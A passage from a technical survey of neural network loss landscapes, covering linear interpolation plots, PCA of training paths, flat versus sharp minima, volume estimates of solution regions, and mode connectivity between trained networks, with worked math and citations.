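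Goodfellow and colleagues knew that training doesn't follow the straight line from the initial to the final weights, but argued that the line shows a downhill route exists. Plotting that route requires the final weights, which are the hard thing to find. A steady fall in loss along the line also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will reach the minimum, as the two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)² shows. At the point (α, α) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the loss is ½(1 − α²)², which falls steadily from ½ to zero as α goes from 0 to 1. Yet gradient descent that starts exactly at (0, 0) never moves, because that point is a saddle, where the gradient is zero.

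Networks can also be easy to train when the loss has a bump on the straight line between their initial and trained weights. Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, trained many small classifiers of digits and clothing and kept those that reached a training loss below 0.1. None of the 136 networks trained by ordinary gradient descent with step sizes of 0.03 or less had a bump. The researchers also trained networks with Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight separately, and batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network during training. All 60 of these networks with step sizes of 0.03 or more had bumps, although their training loss was also below 0.1.

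Lucas and colleagues also drew lines to a trained network from 15 random starting points unrelated to its training. The loss changed along these lines just as it did along the line from the true starting point, so it is hard to treat that line as a record of the loss surface encountered during training. A mixture of a trained network and an unrelated random one is again a trained network plus noise, so the plot seems to measure much the same thing as a random slice.

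The network's outputs may partly explain the steady fall. As α goes from 0 to 1, they trace a curve that ends near the correct answers. Lucas and colleagues proved that, for squared error, if this curve ends exactly at the correct answers and turns by less than 90 degrees in total, the loss must fall all the way, however many hills the surface has elsewhere.

Many modern networks give a different plot, in which the loss stays near the level of random guessing for most of the line and drops only close to the end. This looks like a wide plateau that training has to cross. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022) proves for a simplified model that the plateau is caused by biases, the numbers a network adds regardless of its input. Moving along the line scales up the weights of every layer at once. At a fraction α of the way along, the weights of r layers have a combined effect of roughly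 αʳ times its final size, while the effect of a bias on the output is α times its final size. Halfway along the line with r = 10, the weights have about 0.1% of their final effect and the bias has 50%. The outputs therefore hardly depend on the input, and the loss stays high. Training need not change all the layers in proportion, as the line does, so it need not cross the plateau.

In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) plotted the loss along the straight line from a network's initial weights to its trained weights, and tested whether the shape of that curve predicts the network's accuracy on new images. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in many different ways, usually ten times each, and found every combination of curve shape and accuracy.

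| Change to training | Loss along the line | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from a network already trained on other images | falls steadily | higher |
| Using less training data | falls steadily | lower |
| Fixed step size of 0.01, compared with 0.1 or 0.001 | plateau | higher |
| Much stronger weight decay | plateau | lower |

In one experiment, Vlaar and Frankle took networks whose loss had a bump along the straight line from initial to final weights, and restarted training from the top of the bump. The loss there was higher than at the original random start, but training went faster, the new line had no bump, and the final network was more accurate. The top of the bump was therefore a better starting point, even though it looks like an obstacle in a plot of the loss along the line.

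These results concern accuracy on new images rather than ease of training, so they don't directly contradict Goodfellow and colleagues. The experiments by Lucas and colleagues do, because they concern the training loss. The two later groups disagree about the cause of the bumps. Lucas and colleagues found that bumps were more likely in networks whose weights travelled farther. Vlaar and Frankle found that the loss fell steadily at the largest fixed step size, where the weights travelled farthest, and concluded that distance doesn't reliably predict bumps.

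### Training paths that look two-dimensional

Researchers also plot the path the weights take during training. Since random directions capture almost none of the movement, Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the weights saved after each pass through the data. In a nine-layer image classifier, the first two components contained between 40% and 90% of the variation. Li and colleagues concluded that training paths are extremely low-dimensional, and took this as further evidence of wide, nearly convex regions in the loss surface.

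A path through thousands of unrelated directions can, surprisingly, be captured largely in a two-dimensional plot. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved that the first two principal components of a high-dimensional random walk, in which every step goes in a new random direction, contain about three quarters of its variation.

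The result takes only a few lines if we treat time as continuous. Let the walk take n steps of length 1 in a space with far more than n dimensions, so that any two steps are nearly perpendicular. The position x_t is the sum of the first t steps. The scalar product of two positions therefore just counts the steps they share:

x_s · x_t ≈ min(s, t).

Principal component analysis depends only on these scalar products, so the number of dimensions has dropped out. Write u(t) for the path's coordinate along one component at time t, measured from the average position. It has to satisfy

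∫₀ⁿ min(s, t) u(s) ds + constant = λu(t),

where λ is the variation along that component. Differentiating once gives ∫ₜⁿ u(s) ds = λu′(t). Since u averages zero, u′ must be zero at both ends of the walk. Differentiating again gives u″ = −u/λ. The solutions are cosines:

u_k(t) = cos(πkt/n), with λ_k = n²/(π²k²), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, so component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variation. That is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The first twelve components account for 95%, even though every step of the walk is in a new dimension.

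The plotted path also looks purposeful. Because cos 2φ = 2cos²φ − 1, the first two components trace a parabola, as if the walker had set off in one direction and then curved around an obstacle. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found that the coordinates usually matched the predicted cosines to within the thickness of the plotted line. The path is smooth because each position is the sum of all the steps so far, so slow changes in position accumulate over the whole walk while fast ones largely cancel.

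A random walk gives 76% for two components, which is well inside the 40% to 90% range that Li and colleagues measured. A path at 40% would be less concentrated in two dimensions than a random walk.

A high-dimensional random walk can look like a parabola, a semicircle or a straight line, depending on how it is plotted. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the progress of training along the straight line from its start to its end against its distance from that line. For a random walk of n unit steps, the progress after t steps is about t/√n and the squared distance is about t − t²/n, which gives a semicircle. They noticed this in 2014 and warned that the shape of such a curve conveys very little in high dimensions. Plotting the progress against a random direction instead gives an almost perfectly straight path, because a random direction captures almost none of the walk's movement.

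Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein conclude that training in all their cases resembles a random walk with drift, meaning a tendency to keep moving in one direction over long stretches. They compared their formula for a pure random walk with the training path of a ResNet-50 with about 25 million weights, trained for 150,000 steps on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The later components' shares of the variance resembled those of a random walk, but the first component's share was much too large, especially near the end of training, which they read as drift. The published version adds a small network trained on digits.

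The drift can matter even when it is barely visible in any single step. Suppose each step combines a random part of length 1 with a constant drift of length v. Over n steps, the random parts contribute n²/6 to the total variation and the drift contributes v²n³/12. The two are equal when v = √(2/n), which is about 0.037 for 1,500 steps. The drift then produces half of the variation in the path, even though each step is only about two degrees from perpendicular to it.

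Plots of paths also give a misleading impression of how training ends. In a drawing, a ball with some random jitter settles at the bottom of the bowl and keeps passing through the lowest point. Now suppose that each step pulls the weights back by a fraction p of their distance r from the bottom, and adds noise of length 1. In high dimensions the noise is almost perpendicular to the line to the bottom, so the squared distance after a step is (1 − p)²r² + 1. It stops changing when

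r = 1/√(p(2 − p)).

For p = 0.01, the distance from the bottom is about 7 step lengths. The weights move around on a shell of that radius and almost never come near its center.

Li and colleagues plot training paths that circle the solution while the step size is large and turn sharply inward when it drops. They describe the turn as falling into the nearest local minimum, but a single bowl would produce the same turn. Cutting the step size by a factor of ten reduces both the pull toward the minimum and the noise in each step by a factor of ten, and the distance from the minimum at which the path settles then shrinks by a factor of about three.

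### Recognizing a path that really is low-dimensional

Since the first three components of a random walk already contain 61%, 15% and 7% of the variation, a high share for the first two isn't enough to show that a path lies close to a plane. One better test is to analyse the steps instead of the positions. The n steps of a random walk are all nearly perpendicular to each other, so no component contains much more than 1/n of their variation. If a path lies in a plane, so do its steps, and two components contain all of their variation. Real steps include a lot of noise from the random choice of training examples, so it would be sensible to use the total movement over longer, non-overlapping stretches.

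Another test is to find the two main directions of movement in the first half of training and measure how much of the movement in the second half they capture. If the path stays in a plane, they capture nearly all of it. Even if the plot of the first half looks impressive, they capture only about 0.02% of the squared distance when the path is a random walk in 10,000 dimensions.

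## Flat minima, sharp minima and volume

Another common drawing of the loss surface shows two valleys with equally low floors, one wide and one narrow. Networks at the bottom of the two valleys fit the training examples equally well, but the drawing suggests that the one in the wide valley will generalize better, making fewer mistakes on new examples. New examples give a slightly different loss surface, which the drawing shows as a second curve shifted slightly to one side. The shift barely changes the loss of the network in the wide valley, but it leaves the network in the narrow valley partway up a steep wall.

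Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima correspond to simpler networks. At a flat minimum, we can round off the weights without raising the loss much, so the network takes fewer digits to write down, and models with short descriptions tend to generalize well. Keskar and colleagues revived the idea in 2017, reporting that training with larger batches of examples led to sharper minima and worse generalization.

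### Sharpening a minimum without changing the network

Researchers have meant several things by "flat" and "sharp". Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, examined three definitions. The oldest measures flatness by the volume of the connected region around a minimum θ in which the loss stays below L(θ) + ε. Another measures sharpness by the curvatures at the minimum, usually the largest one or their sum. The definition they adapted from Keskar and colleagues uses the largest rise in loss within a distance ε:

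sharpness(θ) = max (L(θ′) − L(θ)) / (1 + L(θ)), over all θ′ with |θ′ − θ| ≤ ε.

All three run into trouble for the same reason that unnormalized loss plots do: rescaling the layers of a ReLU network changes its weights but not its outputs. Two weights are enough to show the problem. Let the network compute b·max(0, ax), and train it to output 1 for an input of 1. For positive a, the loss is the familiar ½(ab − 1)², and every point on the curve ab = 1 is a perfect solution. The Hessian at such a point is

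[ b²  1 ]
[ 1  a² ],

and its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The largest curvature is therefore 2 at (1, 1), about 100 at (10, 0.1) and about a million at (1000, 0.001). These three networks give the same output for every input, so they generalize equally well.

The largest rise in loss within a distance of 0.1 is about 0.011 at (1, 1) and about 0.5 at (10, 0.1), where a step of that length can reduce the second weight to zero. Volume fails for a different reason, which is that the strip of low loss around the curve has infinite area. Its width in the b direction is 2√(2ε)/a, so its area between a = 1 and a = A is 2√(2ε)·ln A, which grows without limit as A increases. Dinh and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, every minimum has infinite volume in this sense unless one of its layers is all zeros, so volume can't be used to rank those minima.

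The drawing misleads because the width of a valley depends on the units along the horizontal axis, and the rescaling changes those units. This happens with only two weights, so high dimension isn't the cause. Flatness could still predict generalization among the networks that training produces, which may rarely be as lopsided as (1000, 0.001).

### Tests with a scale-invariant measure

An obvious repair is to scale the changes to the size of the weights, as filter normalization does for plots. Kwon and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind, adaptive sharpness, in 2021. One version is

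S(w) = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ| for every weight i.

In the two-weight example, this has the same value all along the curve ab = 1.

Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 predictors of generalization, and sharpness measures performed best, according to *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021). But Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that the early evidence came from small image datasets. They tested adaptive sharpness on larger and more varied collections of networks, mostly transformers, the design used in language models.

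One collection contained 56 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, with error rates on new photographs between 21.8% and 37.2%. Sharpness had either almost no correlation with the error rate or a negative one, and where it was negative, the flatter networks tended to do worse. Another collection contained 72 versions of CLIP, an image model trained on a much larger dataset. Most of these versions had been trained further on ImageNet. The flatter versions did consistently worse on unusual images such as sketches. The last collection contained 50 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds. The correlation between sharpness and error rate never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where the error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

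Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness mostly tracks the step size used in training, and that larger steps tend to end in flatter regions. Larger steps also often improve generalization when a network starts from random weights, so flatness and accuracy go together. When training starts from CLIP, larger steps do more damage to what the model learned from its original dataset, and the correlation reverses.

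Flatter minima do not always generalize better, but looking for flat regions still seems useful when designing training methods. Sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network to keep the highest loss in a neighbourhood of its weights low, improves accuracy on a variety of tasks. *Entropy-SGD* (Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues, 2016) also reported gains from an optimizer designed to find wide valleys.

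### Why width says little about volume

People also argue that training is more likely to find a wide valley because it takes up more volume. In a drawing, a slightly wider valley is only slightly easier to hit. In a million dimensions, a region that is 1% wider in every direction has 1.01^1,000,000, or about 10^4,321, times the volume. Yet the two regions would look almost the same size in any two-dimensional slice.

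A two-dimensional slice can even make the larger of two regions look smaller. Suppose region A is half as wide as region B in 10,000 dimensions and 1% wider in the remaining 990,000. In a slice along two of the 10,000 dimensions, A looks much smaller than B, but its volume is about 10^1,268 times as large.

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, used volume to explain why training finds networks that generalize. They first showed that bad minima exist by "poisoning" the loss with a term that rewards wrong answers on a separate set of images. On photographs of house numbers, a normally trained network classified 97.1% of new images correctly and a poisoned one 28.2%, although both classified every training image correctly. They then estimated the volume of the low-loss region around each minimum by measuring the distance from the minimum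 to the region's edge in 3,000 random directions. Because the regions around good minima were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones, Huang and colleagues concluded that training would almost never reach a bad minimum.

That ratio is less extraordinary than it sounds, because a 9% difference in radius is enough to produce it in 269,722 dimensions, the number of weights in the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The ratio is also between individual minima, so bad minima still occupy more volume in total if they outnumber good ones by more than 10^10,000 to 1. That number isn't absurd in such a space, since choosing a sign for each weight gives about 10^81,000 combinations.

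### Minima with flat directions

The zero eigenvalue in the two-weight example belongs to the direction along the curve ab = 1, where the loss doesn't change. A minimum like this is called degenerate. Neural networks have many degenerate minima because there are usually many ways to change the weights without changing the outputs. The familiar picture of a bowl that curves up in every direction is wrong for these minima.

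Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Watanabe developed, describes such minima by how fast the volume of the low-loss region shrinks as we lower the loss we are willing to tolerate. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, take a small ball around a minimum and let V(ε) be the volume of the part where the loss is within ε of its lowest value. For small ε,

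V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number, often 1. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A bowl in n dimensions has λ = n/2, because the width in each direction is proportional to √ε. If only k directions curve upward and the loss is exactly constant along the others, λ = k/2. The coefficient can be lower still if the loss rises more slowly than a parabola.

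| Loss | Minimum | λ | Effect on volume of a tolerance 10,000 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | (0, 0) | 1 | 10,000 times smaller |
| ½(ab − 1)² | any point with ab = 1 | 1/2 | 100 times smaller |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | (0, 0) | 1/4 | 10 times smaller |

Every curvature of w₁²w₂⁴ is zero at the origin, so the Hessian there reveals nothing about the shape of the region, whereas λ does.

The learning coefficient also avoids the objection from rescaling. Lau and colleagues proved that any smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves it unchanged, and it is ½ everywhere on the curve ab = 1. But it only describes how fast the volume shrinks, so it doesn't determine the volume by itself. The strip of low loss is about seven times narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), and this difference appears only in the constant c.

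To estimate λ, Lau and colleagues perturb the weights with noisy gradient descent, use a spring-like force to keep them near the minimum, and measure how much the loss rises on average. The estimates matched the theoretical values for linear networks with up to 100 million weights. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, whose true λ is unknown, larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimate and raised accuracy on new images. These three results suggest that simpler solutions generalize better, but they may not be independent evidence. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that all three settings change the amount of noise in training, and that studies of sharpness commonly vary them for that purpose.

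### Estimating the volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, tried to measure the volume itself. They count a network as a neighbour of the trained one if every network on the straight line between them makes nearly the same predictions as the trained one. The permitted difference is 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. They weight the volume by the distribution used to initialise the network. The result is the probability that a random initialisation falls in this neighbourhood, so it can't be infinite.

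Huang and colleagues estimate a region's volume by measuring the distance r to its edge in random directions and averaging rⁿ, where n is the number of dimensions. The estimate is right on average, but in practice it is nearly always far too small. Suppose the region is a million-dimensional ellipsoid with radius 1 in half of its dimensions and 100 in the other half. A random direction contains a little of every dimension, and the narrow dimensions limit the distance to the edge, so nearly every measured distance is about 1.4. The ellipsoid has the same volume as a ball of radius 10, so the estimate is too small by about 849,000 orders of magnitude, and a few thousand more samples wouldn't help.

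Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the bias this introduces. They find those directions with little computation by using the record of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer keeps during training. They can't check the result against a known volume, but the chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m. The method that gives the larger estimate is therefore almost certainly closer to the true volume.

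The estimated probability for Pythia 31M, a small language model, is about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or a factor of roughly 10^12 for each of its 31 million weights. The volume shrank during training. In a comparison of two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, the poisoned one ended up with a smaller volume than the normal one, as in the work of Huang and colleagues. However, the poisoned classifier often had the larger volume during about the first 30,000 steps, probably because the poisoning slowed its learning.

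When Scherlis and Belrose tightened the permitted difference ε, the volume around Pythia shrank roughly as ε^(n/2), as it would for an ordinary bowl in n dimensions. This is surprising if degenerate minima are common. They suggest that it happened because they compared predictions instead of training losses, or because the weighting cuts off long flat directions.

### Whether training favours large volumes

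According to the volume hypothesis, good solutions occupy far more of the low-loss part of weight space than bad ones, and this is the main reason training finds them. Some arguments about whether an AI would scheme against its developers use similar reasoning.

Let A be all the low-loss networks that generalize well and B all those that don't. Scherlis and Belrose split the odds of ending in A into two factors, which amount to

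P(A) / P(B) = [V(A) / V(B)] × [D(A) / D(B)].

Here V is the probability that random initial weights lie in the set, and D is the average factor by which training increases the density of networks there. For the hypothesis to hold, V(A) must be much larger than V(B), counting all the minima in each set, and D(B) must not exceed D(A) by enough to cancel that advantage.

The Ds can matter a great deal, because a loss basin is different from a basin of attraction. Suppose a single weight starts at a random point between 0 and 10. Gradient descent takes it to a valley floor 0.1 wide if it starts below 9, and to a floor 0.5 wide if it starts above 9. Guessing weights at random until the loss is low will end on the wide floor 83% of the time, but gradient descent will end on the narrow one 90% of the time. Huang and colleagues measured loss basins, and they list how to identify the basins of attraction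 of good minima as an open question.

A direct test is to draw random weights until a network fits the training examples. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks found this way generalize about as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison with 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. The randomly drawn networks classified 82.8% of new images correctly, and networks trained from the same kind of starting weights as Chiang's classified 83.6% correctly. But those starting weights were so large that the loss became tiny as soon as a network classified the training images correctly, and training practically stopped. With standard starting weights, trained networks reached 96.3%.

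Guessing quickly becomes impractical with more training examples. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, handled larger training sets by studying small networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. They estimated how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, using a random walk that steers away from combinations it has already visited often. The table gives the test accuracy of a typical network that fits all the training images and of one trained by gradient descent, both using their basic design with about 76,000 weights.

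| Training images | Digits, typical | Digits, trained | Clothing, typical | Clothing, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the amount of data grows. They think this may reconcile the results of Peleg and Hein with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used more data and found that typical low-loss networks often did as well as trained ones or better. The evidence for this trend is weaker if we compare error counts instead. On pictures of clothing, typical networks made 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones with 30 images and 1.4 times as many with 600, but on digits the ratio rose from 1.7 to 2.2.

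Whether the volume hypothesis holds also depends on the network's width and depth, even within one simple family of networks. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied networks that multiply weight matrices together to recover a table of numbers with a simple structure from a few measurements. They proved that guessing weights becomes no better than chance as the matrices get wider. For purely linear networks with normalized Gaussian weights, they also proved that guessing becomes perfect as the number of matrices grows. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments.

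Training can also favour the larger region when it contains the worse solution. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained some networks on all 60,000 MNIST digits, which reached about 98% accuracy on new digits, and others on only 60 of them, which reached about 68%. Both kinds of network fit the 60 digits, but on the loss surface for those 60, the region around the worse network was much larger. Adding data shrinks the large regions faster than the small ones, until the region around the better network is the largest left.

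This pattern held for several image datasets but not always for simpler tasks. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions may add up to a large total volume in the exceptions, but they couldn't test this because they only estimated the volumes of single regions. They also trained a network on modular arithmetic for ten times longer than it needed to fit its training examples. Its accuracy on new sums rose dramatically while the volume of the region around it steadily shrank.

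## Separate valleys and the low-loss paths between them

Estimates of the volume around a minimum treat each trained network as if it had its own region of weight space. This fits the usual drawing of two training runs, which start from different random weights and end in separate valleys with a ridge between them.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found the ridge when they trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and measured the error on new images along the straight line between the two networks in each pair. Halfway between two VGG-16 networks, the error reached 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes. For two kinds of ResNet, the worst errors were 80% and 66%.

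The usual measure of the ridge's height is the loss barrier. For two networks θ_A and θ_B, it is

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max [L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − λL(θ_A) − (1 − λ)L(θ_B)], over all λ from 0 to 1.

The subtracted terms are the weighted average of the two networks' own losses, so a steady slope from a worse network to a better one doesn't count as a barrier. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier between them is near zero. ("Mode" here just means a solution that training has found.)

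### Going round a ridge

If a network had only one weight, a ridge between two minima would separate them, because every path from one to the other would cross it. With n weights, a ridge must have n − 1 dimensions to separate two regions. The loss along a straight line between the minima shows the ridge only where the line crosses it, not how far the ridge extends.

The two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)² happens to have a wall that does separate its solutions at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), because a has to pass through zero on the way, where the loss is ½. Now give the network a second hidden unit, so that the loss becomes

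½(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − 1)².

With the weights in the order (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂), the straight line from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (−1, −1, 0, 0) still crosses a ridge of height ½. But the semicircle (cos φ, cos φ, sin φ, sin φ), with φ running from 0 to 180 degrees, joins the same two points at zero loss throughout, since cos²φ + sin²φ = 1. Halfway along, the second unit produces the whole output, so the first unit's weights can pass through zero and change sign without raising the loss.

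The second unit removes the separation because it can take over the first unit's role. Extra dimensions alone are not enough, since a million added weights with no effect on the output would leave the barrier in place. Even weights that do affect the output may not remove it. Take a purely linear network with h inputs, h hidden units and h outputs, trained to copy its input. Its perfect solutions form two separate pieces, because the determinant of the first weight matrix is positive in one piece and negative in the other. (*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) analyses networks of this kind.) With h = 1,000, the network has two million weights, but its solutions still form two pieces. On any path between them, the determinant must pass through zero, where the matrix discards one direction of the input, so for standard Gaussian inputs the loss must reach at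 least ½. This unavoidable barrier is low compared with the loss of 500 for a network that always outputs zero.

### Curved paths between trained networks

Garipov and colleagues searched for low-loss paths between real trained networks, using paths with a single bend. Each path runs straight from one network to a movable point θ, then straight to the other network. Their algorithm repeatedly picks a random point on the path, computes the gradient of the loss there, and moves θ to lower that loss. For every image classifier they tried, it found a path with nearly constant training loss and test error.

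They also plotted the loss on two planes through the same pair of trained ResNet-164 networks. The first plane also contains a third trained network, and all three sit in isolated hollows. The second contains the bend, and a low-loss path joins the original two networks there. Both plots are accurate, but a reader who saw only the first would wrongly conclude that no low-loss path connects the pair.

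Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found such paths independently with a method from chemistry. They placed a series of networks between two trained ones and moved each to reduce its loss, but only at right angles to the path, so that the networks didn't all slide to the ends. Where the loss between neighbouring networks was too high, they inserted another. They applied this method to ten trained networks of each design.

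| Network and image set | Average loss of trained networks | Highest loss on path | Loss of an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small one-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 2.3 |
| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-10 | 0.0008 | 0.0046 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 4.6 |

Draxler and colleagues concluded that the minima are best seen as points in one connected region of low loss. The rises in loss along the paths between them are tiny compared with the loss of an untrained network, and in the deep networks the error on new images went up by no more than about two percentage points. But the training loss rises by up to a factor of eight, so whether there are "essentially no barriers" depends on what the rises are compared with.

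The connected networks made different mistakes, so they were not just rescaled copies of each other. Among the ResNets and DenseNets, any two shared at most 70% of their mistakes. Garipov and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of one trained network with those of a network 40% of the way along the path to the other reduced errors as much as averaging the predictions of the two trained networks.

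Draxler and colleagues attribute the paths to spare capacity. They describe a network with two hidden units that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The units can't gradually swap roles without misclassifying some input, but they can if a third unit stands in for one of them. The measurements fit this explanation, since barriers shrank as networks became wider and deeper. A later proof for ReLU networks with one hidden layer also fits. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) considered the constraints that particular optimizers place on the size of the weights. They proved that in a wide enough network, all the perfect solutions that satisfy one optimizer's constraint are connected. In a narrow example, two popular optimizers, AdamW and Muon, reach solutions in separate regions with a provable barrier between them.

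### A model made of wedges

In *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Fort and Jastrzebski (2019) proposed a model to replace the picture of the loss landscape as valleys. In it, a point in D dimensions is a good network if at least s of its coordinates are zero, and the loss of any other point is its distance to the nearest good one. The good points form many flat (D − s)-dimensional sheets, called wedges.

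With D = 3 and s = 1, the wedges are the three planes on which one coordinate is zero. The points (5, 4, 0) and (0, 5, 4) lie on different planes, and halfway between them, at (2.5, 4.5, 2), the loss is 2. But a path of two straight segments through (0, 5, 0), where the two planes meet, never leaves the good set.

Fort and Jastrzebski built connectedness into their model, so it can't explain why real networks are connected. They tested other predictions of the model on a small CIFAR-10 classifier. If a low-loss path follows one wedge and then another, it should leave the straight line in one direction during its first half and in a different direction during its second. They found that the two directions were almost perpendicular. The model also predicts that low-loss surfaces should join several trained networks at once, and they found these too. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting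 Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) later built such multi-dimensional regions and used them to combine the predictions of many networks with little compute.

### Good networks in random subspaces

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) reports an experiment that is even harder to reconcile with isolated valleys. The researchers restricted training to movement along d random directions from a random starting point. They increased d until good solutions first appeared, and called that value the intrinsic dimension of the problem. For a digit classifier with 199,210 weights, 750 directions were enough to reach 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training.

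Suppose the good networks filled a ball of radius r, with its centre at distance R from the starting point. A random d-dimensional subspace of a D-dimensional space typically captures a fraction √(d/D) of the length of any given vector, so it gets no closer to the centre than about

R√(1 − d/D).

For d = 750 and D = 199,210, this is 0.998R. The subspace would miss the ball unless the ball's radius were at least 99.8% of the distance from the starting point to its centre, and a ball that large would almost touch the starting point. So the good networks can't be confined to a small round region.

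Good solutions can form a thin region that has a great many dimensions. In three-dimensional space, two random lines almost always miss each other, but two random planes meet in a line. More generally, in a space of D dimensions, a flat set with D − s dimensions meets a random d-dimensional subspace whenever d is at least s. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) accordingly defines intrinsic dimension as the number of weights minus the dimension of the set of solutions, which corresponds to s here. On this reading, the good digit classifiers form a set with roughly 198,460 dimensions.

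Counting dimensions isn't quite enough for curved sets. It predicts that a random line in the plane will meet the curve ab = 1, where the loss ½(ab − 1)² is zero, but half of the lines through (0, 0) slope downward and never meet it. Larsen and colleagues take this into account in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* (2021). They found that the chance of success jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as the subspace dimension d passes a threshold, which depends on how large the set of good networks looks from the starting point. The threshold is higher for a lower target loss and lower for a better starting point.

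High dimension matters here because a set can have hundreds of thousands of dimensions and still occupy a negligible share of the volume.

### Straight lines after reordering

Two networks are linearly mode connected if the loss stays low along the straight line between them. This is a stricter condition than being connected by a curved path, which can exist even when the straight line has a high barrier. Frankle and colleagues coined the term in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They trained a network for a while, copied it, and trained the copies further on differently ordered examples. According to the summary in *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022), large image classifiers end up linearly connected if they share the first passes through the data.

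Networks that share nothing usually have a barrier between them, but part of the reason is trivial. Take a network with two hidden ReLUs,

f(x) = b₁·max(0, a₁x) + b₂·max(0, a₂x).

The two-unit network f(x) = b₁ReLU(a₁x) + b₂ReLU(a₂x) computes |x| when a₁ = 1, a₂ = −1 and b₁ = b₂ = 1. It still computes |x| if we swap the two units, so that a₁ = −1 and a₂ = 1. Halfway between these two settings, a₁ and a₂ are both zero, and the output is zero for every input. A plot of the loss along the straight line between them therefore shows a high barrier, even though both endpoints compute the same function. If we reorder the second network's units to match the first's, the two points coincide and the barrier disappears.

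A layer of 512 units has 512! equivalent orderings, more than 10^1166. Two independent training runs therefore have practically no chance of ending with their units in the same order, even if they learn the same units.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that differences in the order of hidden units account for the barriers in general. In the version given in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025), if two networks are wide enough, then with high probability some reordering of one network's units makes the barrier between them small. If the conjecture is right, the many valleys are mostly copies of a single one.

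Ainsworth and colleagues tested this in *Git Re-Basin* (2022). One of their methods, weight matching, looks for the reordering that brings the two networks' weights closest together, without measuring the loss. It removed the barrier between independently trained ResNets, but only very wide ones. According to Ito and colleagues, ResNet-20 had to be 32 times its normal width and VGG-16 four times. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so a ResNet-20 that wide has about a thousand times as many weights as usual. Ainsworth and colleagues acknowledge that linear connectivity between narrow networks "remains elusive", and suspect that reordering is only part of the explanation.

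Jordan and colleagues (2022) extended the results to networks with batch normalization and networks with no normalization. They noticed that averaging weights shrinks the variation in a network's internal values, and rescaled those values to restore it. The rescaling improves the averaged network, but the network is then no longer exactly on the straight line.

The evidence also falls short of the conjecture. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the experiments found a separate reordering for each pair of networks. If we reorder networks B and C to match A, there may still be a ridge between B and C. A single shared valley requires one ordering for each network that works with all the others at once. The paper's own evidence for such a valley is that barriers among three networks fall as the networks get wider.

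### When width is enough

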